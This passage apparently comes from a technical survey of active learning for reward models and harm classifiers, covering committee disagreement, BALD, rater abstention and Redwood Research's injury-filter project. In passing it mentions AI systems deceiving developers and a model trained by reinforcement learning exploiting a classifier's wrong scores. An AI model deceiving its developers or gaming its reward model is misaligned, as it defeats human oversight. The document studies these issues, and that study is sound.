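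The researchers suspected that uncertainty sampling failed because of noise in the raters' answers. Some pairs of summaries are much closer than others, and on the close ones this noise can outweigh what the model still has to learn. But selection by variance should have avoided those pairs, so they ran a second experiment to test the committee itself. They trained a reward model on all the human comparisons and used it in place of the raters, drawing each label at random with the probability that this model predicted. They then knew the true probability for every pair and could measure how wrong the committee was.

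If variance across the committee measures model uncertainty, it should be highest where the committee's error is largest. The rank correlation between variance and error was 0.25 with three members and only 0.36 with 42. Gleave and Irving suspect that the members lacked diversity. Each began as a copy of the same pretrained language model with a new random final layer, then trained on too few labels to move far from that starting point. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) supports this explanation with evidence that shared pretraining data limits the diversity of reward models.

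Their test covered one task and small models (417 million parameters for the selection experiment), and random choice may be hard to beat when all the examples are summaries. Still, *Random Is Hard to Beat* reported a similar result with modern models in 2026. Shared pretraining is hard to avoid, since few developers can afford to pretrain several language models just to measure their disagreement. Developers can make models disagree by training them on different labels, but the disagreement then reflects the labels rather than what the models have yet to learn.

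The most thorough recent comparison is *RewardUQ* (February 2026), from researchers at ETH Zurich. They tested four ways to attach an uncertainty estimate to a reward model:

- several small scoring networks on top of one frozen language model
- several sets of lightweight adjustments to all the layers of a language model
- one model run many times with different parts switched off at random
- a single linear scoring layer with a formula for the uncertainty of its weights

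The researchers trained these methods on three preference datasets, with 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons, starting from language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The linear layer, which isn't a literal committee, scored highest in most settings but fell behind the small scoring networks on one dataset. The starting model and its size made more difference than the method. For the two methods that leave the language model frozen, starting from an existing reward model helped a lot, and the researchers conclude that most earlier work could have done better by starting there.

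The researchers also describe a problem specific to comparisons. Only the gap between rewards matters, so one scoring network can give a pair of outputs rewards of 1 and 0 while another gives them 6 and 5. Both networks score the first output higher by the same amount, but the standard deviation of each output's reward is large. The researchers prevent this false disagreement by adding a penalty that keeps the rewards centred on zero. Another penalty keeps each network close to its own random starting point, so that the networks don't all become alike.

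*RewardUQ* doesn't test whether better estimates lead to better labels or better language models. Its ranking score also doesn't distinguish pairs whose rewards are clearly almost equal from pairs whose rewards are highly uncertain. The score counts a prediction as confident only if the intervals around the two rewards don't overlap. The prediction for two almost identically worded refusals, each with a reward of 2 ± 0.1, is therefore unconfident, and so is the prediction for a pair with rewards of 2 ± 3 and 1 ± 3. More labels would help with the second pair but not with the refusals.

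### Separating a split pool from ignorance

*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, September 2026) uses this distinction to decide which items human experts should label when a language model judges the rest in their place. It defines the correct answer for each item as the distribution of labels in the pool of raters. If half the raters would call a text harmful, a prediction of 50% has no error. Model uncertainty is then the judge's uncertainty about that distribution, and the raters' disagreement is a fact for the judge to predict.

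The method treats the judge's prediction as a number of imaginary labels and adds the real ones to them. Suppose the judge predicts 50% harmful, and its predictions have proved reliable enough to count as five labels. Before any rater has seen the text, there are 2.5 labels on each side. The total uncertainty about the next label is 1 bit, of which 0.13 bits are model uncertainty. If ten raters then split five to five, there are 7.5 labels on each side. The total uncertainty is still 1 bit, but model uncertainty has fallen to 0.05 bits. A rule based on model uncertainty would therefore soon stop sending this text to raters, while one based on total uncertainty would keep sending it.

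Lail fits the weight to existing labels, using features such as how closely an item resembles labeled items.

To test this against known answers, Lail asked a language model to predict the rolls of 500 loaded three-sided dice from written descriptions, some of which contained no useful information. The estimate of model uncertainty had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the actual error and only 0.08 with how evenly the die was balanced (the equivalent of a split pool). The estimate of the split correlated at 0.45 with the true balance and −0.12 with the error. Asking the model how confident it was didn't work, because its stated confidence averaged 91 out of 100 for dice with uninformative descriptions and 15 for dice with the most informative ones, on which its predictions were almost perfect.

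The other test used ChaosNLI, a set of 3,113 pairs of sentences. For every pair, 100 people had judged whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Lail gave the method between 0 and 10 labels per pair and used each rule to choose a tenth of the pairs for further labels. The correct distribution came from raters whose labels the method had not used.

| How the rule ranks the pairs | Error removed |
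|---|---|
| Model uncertainty | 15.0 |
| Fewest labels so far | 14.3 |
| Random order | 8.3 |
| Total uncertainty | 8.2 |

Total uncertainty did no better than chance, which is strong evidence against using it where people really disagree. But model uncertainty did no better than counting labels, within the error bars. The fitted weight was about five labels for nearly every pair, so the ranking mostly followed the label counts. The model uncertainty result was also exploratory. For the version Lail had planned to report first, the improvement over total uncertainty was smaller than the noise.

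This matters for the ordinary active learning loop, in which every candidate in the pool has zero labels, so counting labels can't rank them. If the weight is also about the same for every text, ranking by model uncertainty gives nearly the same order as ranking by total uncertainty, as Lail notes for any case of equal evidence. Success would then depend on a weight that varies with how familiar each text is to the judge. So far this has been tested only on the dice, and Lail says that no public dataset would allow a test on real disagreement.

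### A collapse on subjective text

Inoshita and Ueno reported a much worse result for BALD in *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (May 2026). They used Reddit comments from GoEmotions, in which three to five raters had labelled each comment using 28 emotion categories. Their committee was 30 versions of a final layer on top of a frozen language model. In each of 20 rounds, a selection rule added 500 comments to the training data, and they repeated the experiment three times.

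Final accuracy was 45.3% to 45.6% with random choice, 45.7% to 46.1% with choice by the entropy of the average prediction, and 29.7%, 8.4% and 20.1% with BALD.

Inoshita and Ueno blame the way the rule fills a batch. BALD scores each comment as if it were the only one the raters would label before the next update. Suppose the committee disagrees about expressions of grief, which are rare in the pool. Every comment about grief then gets a high score, and hundreds may go into the same batch, although most would add little after the first few. Rare emotions end up overrepresented in the training data. This explanation is plausible, but they left the obvious test, using the same rule with more varied batches, to future work. Poor estimates may also have contributed. In their tests, the committee's disagreement predicted its own errors less accurately than its total uncertainty did.

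A harm classifier has only two classes, but the harmful one can be far rarer than any emotion in GoEmotions, so a similar imbalance is possible. The random stream in OpenAI's selection would limit its effect, because it adds some ordinary texts to the training data whatever the committee picks.

The result counts against the argument from texts A and B. BALD ignores disagreement among raters, so it should have had its greatest advantage on text that divides them. Instead it failed badly, while the cruder rule worked. Lail's results point the other way, but most of the advantage in that test came from knowing how many labels each item already had. The theory behind mutual information is sound, but in practice the committee that supplies the predictions is the weak point.

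### What binary labels reveal about raters

Suppose that developers train a good committee on tens of thousands of binary labels, one for each text, and that all its members predict 0.5 for some new text. The labels support the conclusion that about half of the texts the models treat as similar were labeled "harmful", but not the stronger conclusion that raters would be in doubt about the new text.

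The uncertainty that committee members share can still reflect disagreement among people. Inoshita and Ueno trained one version of their model on majority labels, which leave out the individual votes on each comment. They averaged the uncertainty shared by its 30 members for each emotion, and this had a rank correlation of 0.42 with how often raters disagreed about that emotion in the test data. The figure is imprecise because there were only about two dozen emotions, but a model can apparently learn which kinds of text divide people without seeing two opinions on one text.

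The committee can also agree on 0.5 when no rater is in doubt. Suppose half the messages containing a slur come from victims reporting abuse and half from the abusers. Raters label every report harmless and every attack harmful. If the models' features don't distinguish the two, every model predicts 0.5, the mutual information falls to zero, and BALD stops selecting these messages. The uncertainty looks irreducible, though a better model would remove it. Models with no relevant training data can also agree on even odds, as Lail's judge did for the three sides of a die when the description was uninformative.

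If unsure raters all choose "not harmful", the committee learns a probability of harm near 0 for such texts, and the raters' doubt doesn't show up in its predictions. Vote entropy, total uncertainty and mutual information are then all close to zero, so none of these rules would select similar texts for rating again. The probability moves towards 0.5, where a selection rule might pick the texts, only if unsure raters guess at random.

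Repeated labels on the same text help with part of this. In Lail's model, if the judge predicts 30% harmful, the first label has a 30% chance of being "harmful" whether the prediction has a weight of 1 label or 1,000. After one "harmful" label, the probability of another is (0.3 + 1)/(1 + 1), or 65%, at a weight of 1, but stays at about 30% at a weight of 1,000. A dataset with one label per text therefore contains no direct evidence of how much to trust the predictions, and a committee has to rely on which texts its models treat as similar.

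Having several people rate each text would show how their answers split, but one answer from each person wouldn't show whether the split came from firm opposing views or from guessing. Lail's method doesn't need to tell these apart, because collecting more labels removes neither. Developers deciding how to handle a contested text do need to, so they have to ask the same people the same question again or let them answer that they don't know.

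## Choosing examples when the rater may not be able to answer

When raters can answer that they don't know, some questions get no label. Selection rules that favour borderline examples probably lose the most labels, because raters tend to skip those examples. Developers can reduce this loss by predicting which questions raters can answer, and they can recover part of it by treating a skipped question as evidence.

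### Questions that people can answer

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) studies robots that learn a person's preferences by showing two movements and asking which is better. Suppose a person wants a robot to fetch plates at some speed between 0 and 10 metres per second, and every speed in that range is equally likely. Asking whether 4.9 or 5.1 is better would cut the possibilities in half, but hardly anyone could see the difference. Comparing 2 with 8 would also divide the range at 5, and people could answer.

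Bıyık and colleagues used mutual information, the quantity behind BALD, to find questions that are easier for the person to answer. Mutual information is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. They interpret the first term as the robot's uncertainty about the answer and the second as the human's uncertainty when answering. The rule therefore selects questions whose answers the robot can't predict but the person can give with confidence. In a committee of reward models, each model represents one guess about what the person wants, and a prediction of 0.5 means that, under that guess, the person will find the choice hard.

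The formula doesn't directly measure difficulty. It takes the human's uncertainty from a Bradley-Terry model, which assumes people are unsure only when two rewards are close. A layperson comparing two answers about heart medicines may not know which is better even though one is dangerous and the other is fine, but the rule would class that question as easy. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is only as good as its model of the person.

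They wanted to replace a popular rule called volume removal. It gives every possible reward function a weight and, after each answer, multiplies the weight by the probability that the function had assigned to that answer. The total weight shrinks, and the rule selects the question with the largest expected loss. If the average predictions are p̄(A) and p̄(B), the expected loss is

1 − p̄(A)² − p̄(B)²

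If A and B are identical, every reward function predicts 0.5, so every weight halves whichever answer the person gives. A loss of one half is the most a two-option question can achieve, so this question gets the top score. But the robot learns nothing from the answer, because all the weights shrink by the same factor.

Since the formula uses only the average prediction, it ranks two-option questions in the same order as uncertainty sampling. Bıyık and colleagues think the formula worked in earlier studies because the search for the best question often stopped at a different, more useful one. Developers who rank a fixed pool of outputs can't count on that, and the formula would rank two refusals that differ only by a comma at the top.

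In simulations with 100 artificial users, choosing questions by mutual information led to faster learning than choosing them by volume removal on all four tasks, which included driving a car and throwing objects into baskets. Bıyık and colleagues then tested the rules with 15 people in two simulated tasks and 12 people with a real robot arm. The participants found the mutual-information questions easier. In the simulated tasks, they also reported fewer pairs they couldn't tell apart and preferred the movements the robot learned from those questions.

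The robot experiments had an advantage over Gleave and Irving's language-model committees. The reward was a weighted sum of a few known features, such as speed and distance from another car, so the researchers could sample plausible rewards directly instead of relying on a few similar networks. The results are good evidence for the formula, but they don't show that a language model can make the predictions the formula requires.

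(The 2019 paper also contains a proof that choosing one question at a time comes close to the best possible sequence. In a longer version, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, write that mutual information has no such guarantee, because it lacks a property that the proof needs when later questions depend on earlier answers.)

### Adding "about equal"

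Bıyık and colleagues also let the simulated users answer "about equal". Their model has one new parameter, δ, for the smallest difference that a person can perceive:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − (rA − rB)))

P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + (rA − rB)))

P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(A) × P(B)

If δ is 0, no rater answers "about equal" and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. If δ is 1, the value used in most of the simulations, raters call two equally good outputs "about equal" 46% of the time and pick each output 27% of the time. When the rewards differ by 3, they pick the better output 88% of the time, the worse one 2% and "about equal" 10%. δ would have to be about 2.9 for raters to call equally good outputs "about equal" 90% of the time.

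The acquisition rule has the same form as before, with three probabilities in place of two. For C models it is

H(p̄A, p̄B, p̄E) − [H(pA₁, pB₁, pE₁) + … + H(pA_C, pB_C, pE_C)] / C

where E stands for "about equal" and H(a, b, e) = −a log₂ a − b log₂ b − e log₂ e. The table shows how the two rules would score three pairs of outputs if δ is 1.

| Reward gaps that four models predict | Volume removal, two answers | Volume removal, three answers | Mutual information, two answers | Mutual information, three answers |
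|---|---|---|---|---|
| All predict a tie: 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0 | 0 |
| They disagree about the winner: 3, 3, −3, −3 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| They disagree about whether it is a tie: 0, 0, 3, 3 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.31 |

Bıyık and colleagues note that the third answer stops a pair of identical options from being the best possible question for volume removal. They are right, because an even three-way split would score higher, at 0.67. But here the tie still scores higher than both useful pairs, so the third answer doesn't fix the rule.

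For mutual information, a third answer of "about equal" matters most when the models disagree about whether the outputs are tied. Under forced choice, a rater who sees no difference may pick A anyway, and that label counts as evidence for the models that predicted a win for A. "About equal" would count against them, so offering it raises the value of the question by about half.

In the simulations, the three-answer version learned faster than forced choice, partly because users gave fewer wrong answers. Discarding the "about equal" answers slowed learning in three of the four tasks. Offering "about equal" still helped when δ varied between users and the robot had to estimate it. However, the simulated users answered exactly as the formula predicts, and the people in the other tests could choose only A or B.

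The formula treats every "about equal" label as evidence that the reward gap is small. That is correct for two refusals in almost the same words. But if a rater chooses "about equal" because they don't understand two answers about heart medicines well enough to compare them, the reward model learns that the answers are equally good. Abstentions therefore need a separate model.

### Raters who abstain near the boundary

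Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi (2016), in *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers*, return to the guessing game with a hidden cutoff between 0 and 1, but their raters can make mistakes or abstain. They assume that raters abstain more often the closer an example is to the cutoff. A high abstention rate is then a sign that the cutoff is near, even if nobody gives a label. Their algorithm works as follows:

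1. Ask repeatedly about the points one quarter, one half and three quarters of the way along the interval that contains the cutoff.
2. Compare the abstentions. If raters abstain significantly more at the halfway point than at the quarter point, the cutoff must be closer to the halfway point, so drop the first quarter of the interval. If they abstain significantly more at the halfway point than at the three-quarter point, drop the last quarter.
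3. Compare the labels as well. If raters mostly label the quarter point "not harmful", the cutoff lies above it, so drop the first quarter. If they mostly label the three-quarter point "harmful", drop the last quarter.
4. As soon as one of these comparisons is decisive, start again with the part of the interval that is left.

Each round removes a quarter of the interval, so 14 rounds reduce its length from 1 to less than 0.02.

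The analysis compares raters who abstain with raters who guess. Suppose that a share 1 − d of raters don't know the answer for an example at distance d from the cutoff. If they abstain, the number of questions needed to locate the cutoff to within ε grows roughly as 1/ε. If they guess at random, it grows roughly as 1/ε². For a precision of 0.01, that means 100 questions versus 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The same number of raters don't know the answer in both cases, but guessing requires more questions because the guesses are mixed in with the real labels.

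This is a strong theoretical argument for an "unsure" button in active learning, but it holds only if the abstention rate keeps rising all the way to the cutoff. If raters abstain 68% of the time everywhere between 0.2 and 0.4, the algorithm can't use their abstentions to locate the cutoff within that range and has to rely on the labels.

Yan and colleagues also write that a wrong label can mislead the algorithm but "an abstention response never does". That holds only if abstentions peak at the cutoff. Suppose the cutoff for harm is 0.5, but raters abstain most at 0.7 because texts of that severity are full of drug slang that few raters understand. Comparing abstention rates would then lead the algorithm towards 0.7, and it could discard the true cutoff.

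The algorithm also needs independent answers to the same question. A crowd of raters can provide them, but a single rater who didn't understand a text the first time will probably skip it again.

### Learning a rater's habits

Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Active Learning with Abstention Feedbacks*, assume that asking the same rater again is useless and that every skipped question uses up part of the budget. They train one model to predict an example's label and another to predict the probability s that the rater will skip it. A label updates both models, while a skip updates only the second.

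Their main rule selects the example with the highest value of

1 − s² − (1 − s)² [p² + (1 − p)²]

where p is the predicted probability of "harmful". This is the volume-removal formula again, with "no answer" as the third outcome. If p is 0.5, a text that the rater is certain to label scores 0.5. The score rises to a maximum of 0.67 when the chance of a skip is one in three, then falls to 0.19 at nine in ten and to 0 when a skip is certain. The rule thus avoids texts that the rater will almost certainly skip, but it prefers a moderate risk to none, because the outcome also improves the model of the rater. That makes more sense for a rater who stays for several projects, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest carrying the abstention model over from one project to the next.

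The method was tested on newsgroup posts with artificial raters. When the raters skipped posts that had nothing to do with the task, the method beat both random choice and ordinary active learning once the skipped share passed 40%. When they skipped the posts nearest the boundary, as raters of harmful text probably would, the method helped only if the skipped share was between 20% and 40%. Outside that range, neither it nor ordinary active learning did much better than random choice.

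But when the researchers gave the method a good estimate of the abstention rates in advance, it did very well even with raters who skipped hard posts. Developers could make such an estimate from the "undecided" answers in earlier projects if they have kept them. Otherwise, they would have to use part of the new budget to relearn what the raters skip.

### What a skipped question is worth

In the method of Nguyen and colleagues, an abstention reveals nothing about the boundary between harmful and harmless, because the two models are independent. Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan link them. Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan (2026), in *Risk-optimal active learning with informative abstention*, calculate how much a question is worth whether or not it produces a label:

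K(y) = r(y) J(y) + r(y)(1 − r(y)) qqᵀ

The symbols have these meanings:

- y stands for the features of an example (not, as earlier, for its label).
- r(y) is the probability that the rater answers.
- J(y) is the Fisher information in a label, a matrix that measures how precisely the label would help to pin down the classifier's parameters.
- q is a list with one number per parameter. Each number is the rate at which the log-odds of an answer, log(r/(1 − r)), change as that parameter increases.
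- qqᵀ is the matrix formed by multiplying every number in q by every other and by itself.

The term r(y)J(y) is the value of a label multiplied by the probability of getting one. If raters answer only 16% of questions about a certain kind of text, this term makes a question about it worth 16% of a guaranteed label. The term r(y)(1 − r(y))qqᵀ is the value of seeing whether the rater answers. Its factor r(y)(1 − r(y)) is zero if the outcome is certain in advance and largest if the rater is equally likely to answer or not.

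Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan rank examples by the expected reduction in the classifier's error rate, which they derive from K(y). Information raises an example's rank only if it helps place the boundary between the classes.

They then assume that the log-odds of an answer depend on the entropy U of the classifier's prediction:

log-odds of an answer = η₀ + η₁U

A negative η₁ means that the rater skips examples more often when the classifier is unsure about them. Since U depends on where the boundary is, the pattern of abstentions contains information about the boundary's position.

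Surprisingly, an abstention exactly at the boundary contains none of this information. In their example with one feature, the part of q that belongs to the classifier's parameters is

−η₁ (α + βy) τ(1 − τ) (1, y)

where τ is the predicted probability of one class and α + βy is its log-odds. At the boundary τ is 0.5 and the log-odds are 0, so the whole expression is 0. The reason is that entropy reaches its maximum there. Near a maximum a curve is almost flat, so moving the boundary slightly in either direction hardly changes U or the chance of an answer. Far from the boundary the curve is flat again, because the prediction is nearly certain. In between it is steep, and an abstention on a text that looked fairly easy suggests that the boundary is closer to that text than the classifier had estimated.

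This result assumes that the developers know η₀ and η₁. In practice they must estimate these "nuisance" parameters, which describe the rater and are of no interest in themselves. Estimating them uses some of the information in the abstentions. The adjusted value of an abstention is not necessarily zero at the boundary, because a question there still helps the developers estimate how the rater's willingness to answer depends on difficulty.

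The adjustment also creates a problem for rules that select only borderline examples. If every question has the same entropy, a rater who skips 84% of all questions looks the same as one who answers most easy questions and skips only hard ones. The developers need some easy examples to tell the two apart, and the random stream in OpenAI's selection would supply them.

### How much the rule gains

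Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan tested their rule in simulations with one feature and a known boundary. They set the average response rate to 40% and varied how strongly the chance of a response depended on difficulty. With the strongest dependence, raters answered about 86% of the easiest questions but only 16% at the boundary. The table shows the excess risk (the classifier's error rate minus the lowest possible error rate) after 900 questions, in thousandths and averaged over 500 runs.

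| Selection rule | Abstention unrelated to difficulty | Moderately related | Strongly related |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.977 | 0.520 | 0.331 |
| Entropy (uncertainty) sampling | 0.520 | 0.609 | 0.634 |
| Value of the label, discounted by response rate | 0.510 | 0.463 | 0.176 |
| Full rule | 0.554 | 0.359 | 0.172 |

Entropy sampling went from nearly the best rule to clearly the worst. With strong dependence, the rater answered only about 20% of its questions, compared with about 40% for the discounted and full rules, which both selected examples further from the boundary. Random choice improved from left to right, probably because the classifier was also trained on abstentions under every rule, and abstentions were more informative when they depended on difficulty.

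With strong dependence, nearly all of the benefit came from the discount. The full rule led the discounted one by only 0.004, and each figure had a standard error of 0.010. With moderate dependence, it led by 0.104. To isolate the value of counting abstentions in the ranking, Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan removed only that term from the full rule. This made a statistically significant difference in just one setting, moderate dependence with 900 questions, where the term reduced excess risk by 23%, or about one error per 10,000 examples.

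A more realistic test used 2,999 consumer complaints that ten people had sorted into product categories, with the option to abstain. Individual response rates ranged from about 75% to 97%. People labeled 97% of the complaints that were easiest for a classifier and 83% of the hardest, so abstention rose with difficulty, though far less than in the simulation.

The classifiers started with 300 randomly chosen questions. After 150 additional questions, entropy sampling had the lowest error rate, 24.6%, compared with 25.8% for the full rule. It was still slightly ahead after 300 more. After 600 more, the full rule had the lowest error rate, 23.1%, compared with 23.5% for entropy sampling and 23.2% for the discounted rule. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference from the discounted rule was significant, and it amounted to about one fewer error per 900 complaints.

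A rule that ignored abstention and chose the most valuable labels also reached 23.2%. When raters answer most questions, developers have little to gain from modelling which ones they skip. The case for modelling abstention is much stronger if raters usually leave borderline texts unanswered.

### If the returned labels are wrong

The main assumption in Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan's theory is that every returned label is correct. In the complaints test, they made this true by keeping each person's real abstentions but replacing their real answers with the correct category. The results therefore describe people who abstain whenever they would otherwise have made a mistake. Some raters of borderline harmful text will instead guess, even when they can choose "unsure", and their labels near the boundary will be worth less than r(y)J(y).

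The theory also assumes that two texts with the same features are equally likely to get an answer, even if their true labels differ. If some raters press "unsure" to avoid admitting that they find a racist joke harmless, this assumption fails and the answered questions are no longer a fair sample. Finally, the theory assumes that the formula for the response rate is correct. It would be wrong, for example, if raters skipped texts because of slang or length. Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan leave open how the rule performs when the formula is wrong.

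Yan and colleagues allow wrong labels, and in their analysis abstentions are most useful when the labels near the boundary are poor. But their method requires abstentions to be most frequent at the boundary, and it addresses a geometric problem simpler than classifying text. Borderline labelling needs a method that both tolerates guesses and estimates a realistic pattern of abstention from the data, but each method so far does only one of these.

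### Asking someone else

After an "undecided" answer, developers can pay a second rater to label the same example or pay for a label on a new one. *Re-Active Learning* (Lin, Mausam and Weld, 2016) studies the same trade-off for wrong labels. A second label reduces noise in the training set, while a new example makes the set larger and more varied.

Whether to send a skipped text to a second rater depends partly on how likely that rater is to answer. Suppose that 90% of the texts in a pool are clear and raters skip 5% of those, while 10% are unclear and raters skip 80% of those. A rater shown a new text will label it 87.5% of the time. If one rater has skipped a text, there is a 64% chance that it is unclear, and a second rater will label it only 47% of the time. If the second rater also skips it, the chance that it is unclear rises to 97%, and a third rater will label it only 23% of the time.

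With these numbers, a label from a second rater costs nearly twice as much as a label for a new text. That may be worth paying for a text near the acceptance threshold. A third rater is harder to justify, but the second "undecided" was not a waste, because it showed that the problem was almost certainly the text and not the first rater. At that point the developers should read the text and check whether it lacks context or the policy lacks a rule. (If the first rater gave a reason, they may not need the second rater to find this out.)

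Bıyık and colleagues describe a general version of this calculation. They subtract a penalty for each question, based for example on the time it takes to answer, from the information they expect it to provide. They stop when no remaining question's expected information exceeds its penalty. Developers can rank second opinions alongside new examples in this way if they can estimate the chance of getting an answer.

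### When the split itself matters

If developers want to know how raters divide over a text, they need more than one label for it, however confident each rater is. Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, a survey of such cases, that the usual selection rules don't allow for labelling an example several times. They also reject entropy sampling for these tasks, because high entropy may be the correct prediction.

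As an alternative, Baumler, Sotnikova and Daumé (2023) first train a model to predict how much raters will disagree about each text. Their rule then selects the texts where the entropy of the predicted rater answers differs most from the entropy of the classifier's prediction. Suppose the classifier gives the story about the teenager a probability of 0.5 and the raters will probably split evenly. Both entropies are 1 bit, so the difference is 0 and the rule does not select the story. If the classifier also gives 0.5 to the warning about bleach and ammonia, but the raters will probably agree, the difference is close to 1 bit and the rule sends the warning to a rater.

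The rule can also select texts that the classifier is confident about. If the classifier gives a text a 2% chance of being harmful and the raters will probably split evenly, the difference is 0.86 bits. Uncertainty sampling would ignore this text, and so would a committee whose members all predicted 2%. Singh and Pakrashi found many images on which the classifiers agreed but the raters didn't. It makes sense to ask several raters at once about such an example. The method needs a starting set of texts with several labels each, and its predictions of disagreement will be least reliable for unfamiliar kinds of text.

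Developers may also have to choose which rater to ask. *ACTOR* (2023), by Wang and Plank, uses a classifier with a separate output layer for each rater to predict what each person would answer, and then selects raters for each example. Van der Meer and colleagues (2024) select raters so that the labels represent a range of views, an approach called annotator-centric active learning. If an older rater is undecided about a joke that depends on teenage slang, a method like these could send the joke to a younger rater.

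Gruber and colleagues add that the choice may include language models, which can report a distribution of answers instead of a single label, but they warn about the models' biases and lack of accountability. If the same family of models wrote the output, scored it and settled the raters' doubts, its mistakes could go unnoticed at every stage.

Choosing a different rater can also go wrong if the developers misjudge the reason for a disagreement. According to Gruber and colleagues, most methods treat all differences between raters either as errors or, like ACTOR and the work of van der Meer and colleagues, as real differences of opinion. Under the second assumption, a rater who misread the text counts as holding a minority view, and the developers may look for more people who share it.

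## The injury classifier: three answers and a strict threshold

In August 2021, Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety lab, started a project to build a language model that could continue fan fiction without ever describing an injury. The fictional injuries stood in for things a future AI system must never do, such as deceiving its developers. The project used a harm classifier and raters who could answer "Unsure", and it included a public argument about which borderline examples to label.

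### From reward model to filter

Buck Shlegeris described the plan in a post that autumn. The lab would first train a classifier to predict, from a short passage and a proposed next sentence, whether a person would say the sentence involved an injury. A language model would then write one sentence after another until the classifier accepted one. Because this takes several attempts, the lab meant to then train the language model to write acceptable sentences the first time, probably by reinforcement learning with the classifier as the reward model.

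The project ended before the classifier was used as a reward model. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) used it only as a filter, so their results are weak evidence of how well it would have worked in reinforcement learning. A filter screens sentences that the language model would have written anyway, whereas reinforcement learning would have trained the model to write whatever the classifier scored as safe, including sentences it scored wrongly.

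Shlegeris wanted the classifier to be conservative. It could reject many harmless sentences, as long as it never accepted an injurious one and the filtered stories stayed about as good as the unfiltered ones. The project was meant to prevent wrong acceptances, while a wrong rejection only makes the language model write another sentence, and most stories can continue in many ways.

### Counting "Unsure" as "Yes"

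Raters chose "Yes", "Unsure" or "No" to say whether the new sentence contained an injury. An injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and illness and death counted. Raters had to go by the most natural interpretation of the text. These rules were hard to apply to some fan fiction. Damage to robots and skeletons didn't count, so raters asked about vampires and about the Terminator, who is a cyborg. In the stories of one large fan community, characters who at first seem mindless later turn out to be sentient, so a rater who sees only a fight scene can't know whether anyone in it can be injured. Raters could be unsure because the rules were unclear, as with vampires, or because they lacked context, as with the fight scene, but the "Unsure" label doesn't show which.

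For training, Ziegler and colleagues treated every "Unsure" as injurious, because they wanted a conservative classifier. Most of the training texts (89%) had only one label. If a text had conflicting labels, they used the one from the lab's own staff if there was one, and otherwise the most common one. They broke ties by choosing the most injurious label, ranking "Yes" above "Unsure" and "Unsure" above "No".

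A classifier trained this way learns the probability that a rater will answer anything other than "No". For the story about the teenager who skips meals, two of ten raters were sure it was harmful and eight didn't know, so that probability is near 1. It would be the same if all ten were sure the story was harmful. This method therefore loses the difference between doubt and certainty, which other ways of training on undecided answers can partly keep.

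The tie rule also discards disagreement, and it makes the label depend on how many people rated the text. If half of all raters would call a text injurious, it gets an injurious label 50% of the time with one rater and 75% of the time with two.

How much this matters depends on the acceptance threshold. Ziegler and colleagues looked for the strictest threshold that didn't noticeably lower the quality of the stories. To measure quality, they asked raters to compare pairs of sentences and counted "same quality" as half a win for each, although they counted undecided answers about injury as "Yes". The final classifier's threshold was 0.18%, so the filter rejected any sentence with a higher predicted probability of injury.

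Suppose that 1% of raters would answer "Yes" to a certain kind of sentence and 5% would answer "Unsure". The filter blocks the sentence however "Unsure" is counted, because the 1% alone is over the threshold. If only 0.1% would answer "Yes" and 1% "Unsure", the filter lets the sentence through when "Unsure" counts as "No", but blocks it when "Unsure" counts as "Yes" or even as a tenth of a "Yes". With a threshold this strict, counting "Unsure" as a full "Yes" adds very little caution compared with counting it as a tenth of one.

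These calculations assume that the scores are calibrated, so that 1% of the texts with a score of 1% are injurious. Shlegeris called the 2021 classifier "extremely uncalibrated". Injurious texts were rare in the training data, so the 2022 classifier was trained on each one up to five times, which alone could multiply the odds it predicts by five. If so, a score of 0.18% would correspond to a real probability of about 0.04%.

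### Label at 50% or at 99%?

The lab had far more unlabelled texts than it could pay people to read. Shlegeris argued for labelling those just past the acceptance threshold. Suppose the filter accepts a text only if the classifier is at least 99% sure it is safe. Labels on texts below that threshold can't expose a wrong acceptance, because the filter rejects them anyway. Above it, if the scores are calibrated, 0.9% of the texts rated 99.1% safe are injurious, compared with 0.1% of those rated 99.9% safe, so labelling a text from the first group is nine times as likely to expose an error as labelling one from the second.

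A critic objected in the comments that the lab should label texts rated 50%, as in ordinary uncertainty sampling. In any text, either someone is hurt or nobody is, so the percentage measures the classifier's uncertainty rather than the severity of an injury, and labels should go where that uncertainty is greatest. On this view, the strict threshold is a safety margin for using the classifier and has no bearing on how to train it.

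Another commenter replied that only errors at the threshold matter. The filter rejects an injurious text whether it is rated 50% safe or 0%, but lowering a rating from 99.1% to 98.9% corrects a mistake. The critic accepted this for the individual text but answered that its label also helps the classifier tell injurious texts from harmless ones in general, and that this is worth more.

| Classifier's rating | Injurious texts per 10,000 | Of these, accepted by the filter | Entropy of one label |
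|---|---|---|---|
| 50% safe | 5,000 | 0 | 1 bit |
| 99.1% safe | 90 | 90 | 0.07 bits |
| 99.9% safe | 10 | 10 | 0.01 bits |

At exactly 99% the entropy is 0.08 bits, so a label at 50% can carry about twelve times as much information as one at the threshold, but it can't directly expose any of the filter's errors. Both calculations are correct, and the disagreement is over how far the effect of one label spreads. If retraining on a label shifts the scores of similar texts by a small amount, only labels near the threshold change any decisions. If it shifts the scores of many texts by a lot, labels at 50% may correct more of the filter's errors than labels at 99.1% do.

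In September 2021, for example, the classifier accepted a story in which the narrator fires a gun at a man and then says, "It had the effect that you'd expect." Labels on other euphemisms that it rated near 50% might have taught it to reject this one. The critic's rule probably works better early on, when the classifier can't yet separate the obvious cases and a rating of 99.1% means little. Shlegeris's rule makes more sense for an accurate classifier with a few errors left to find.

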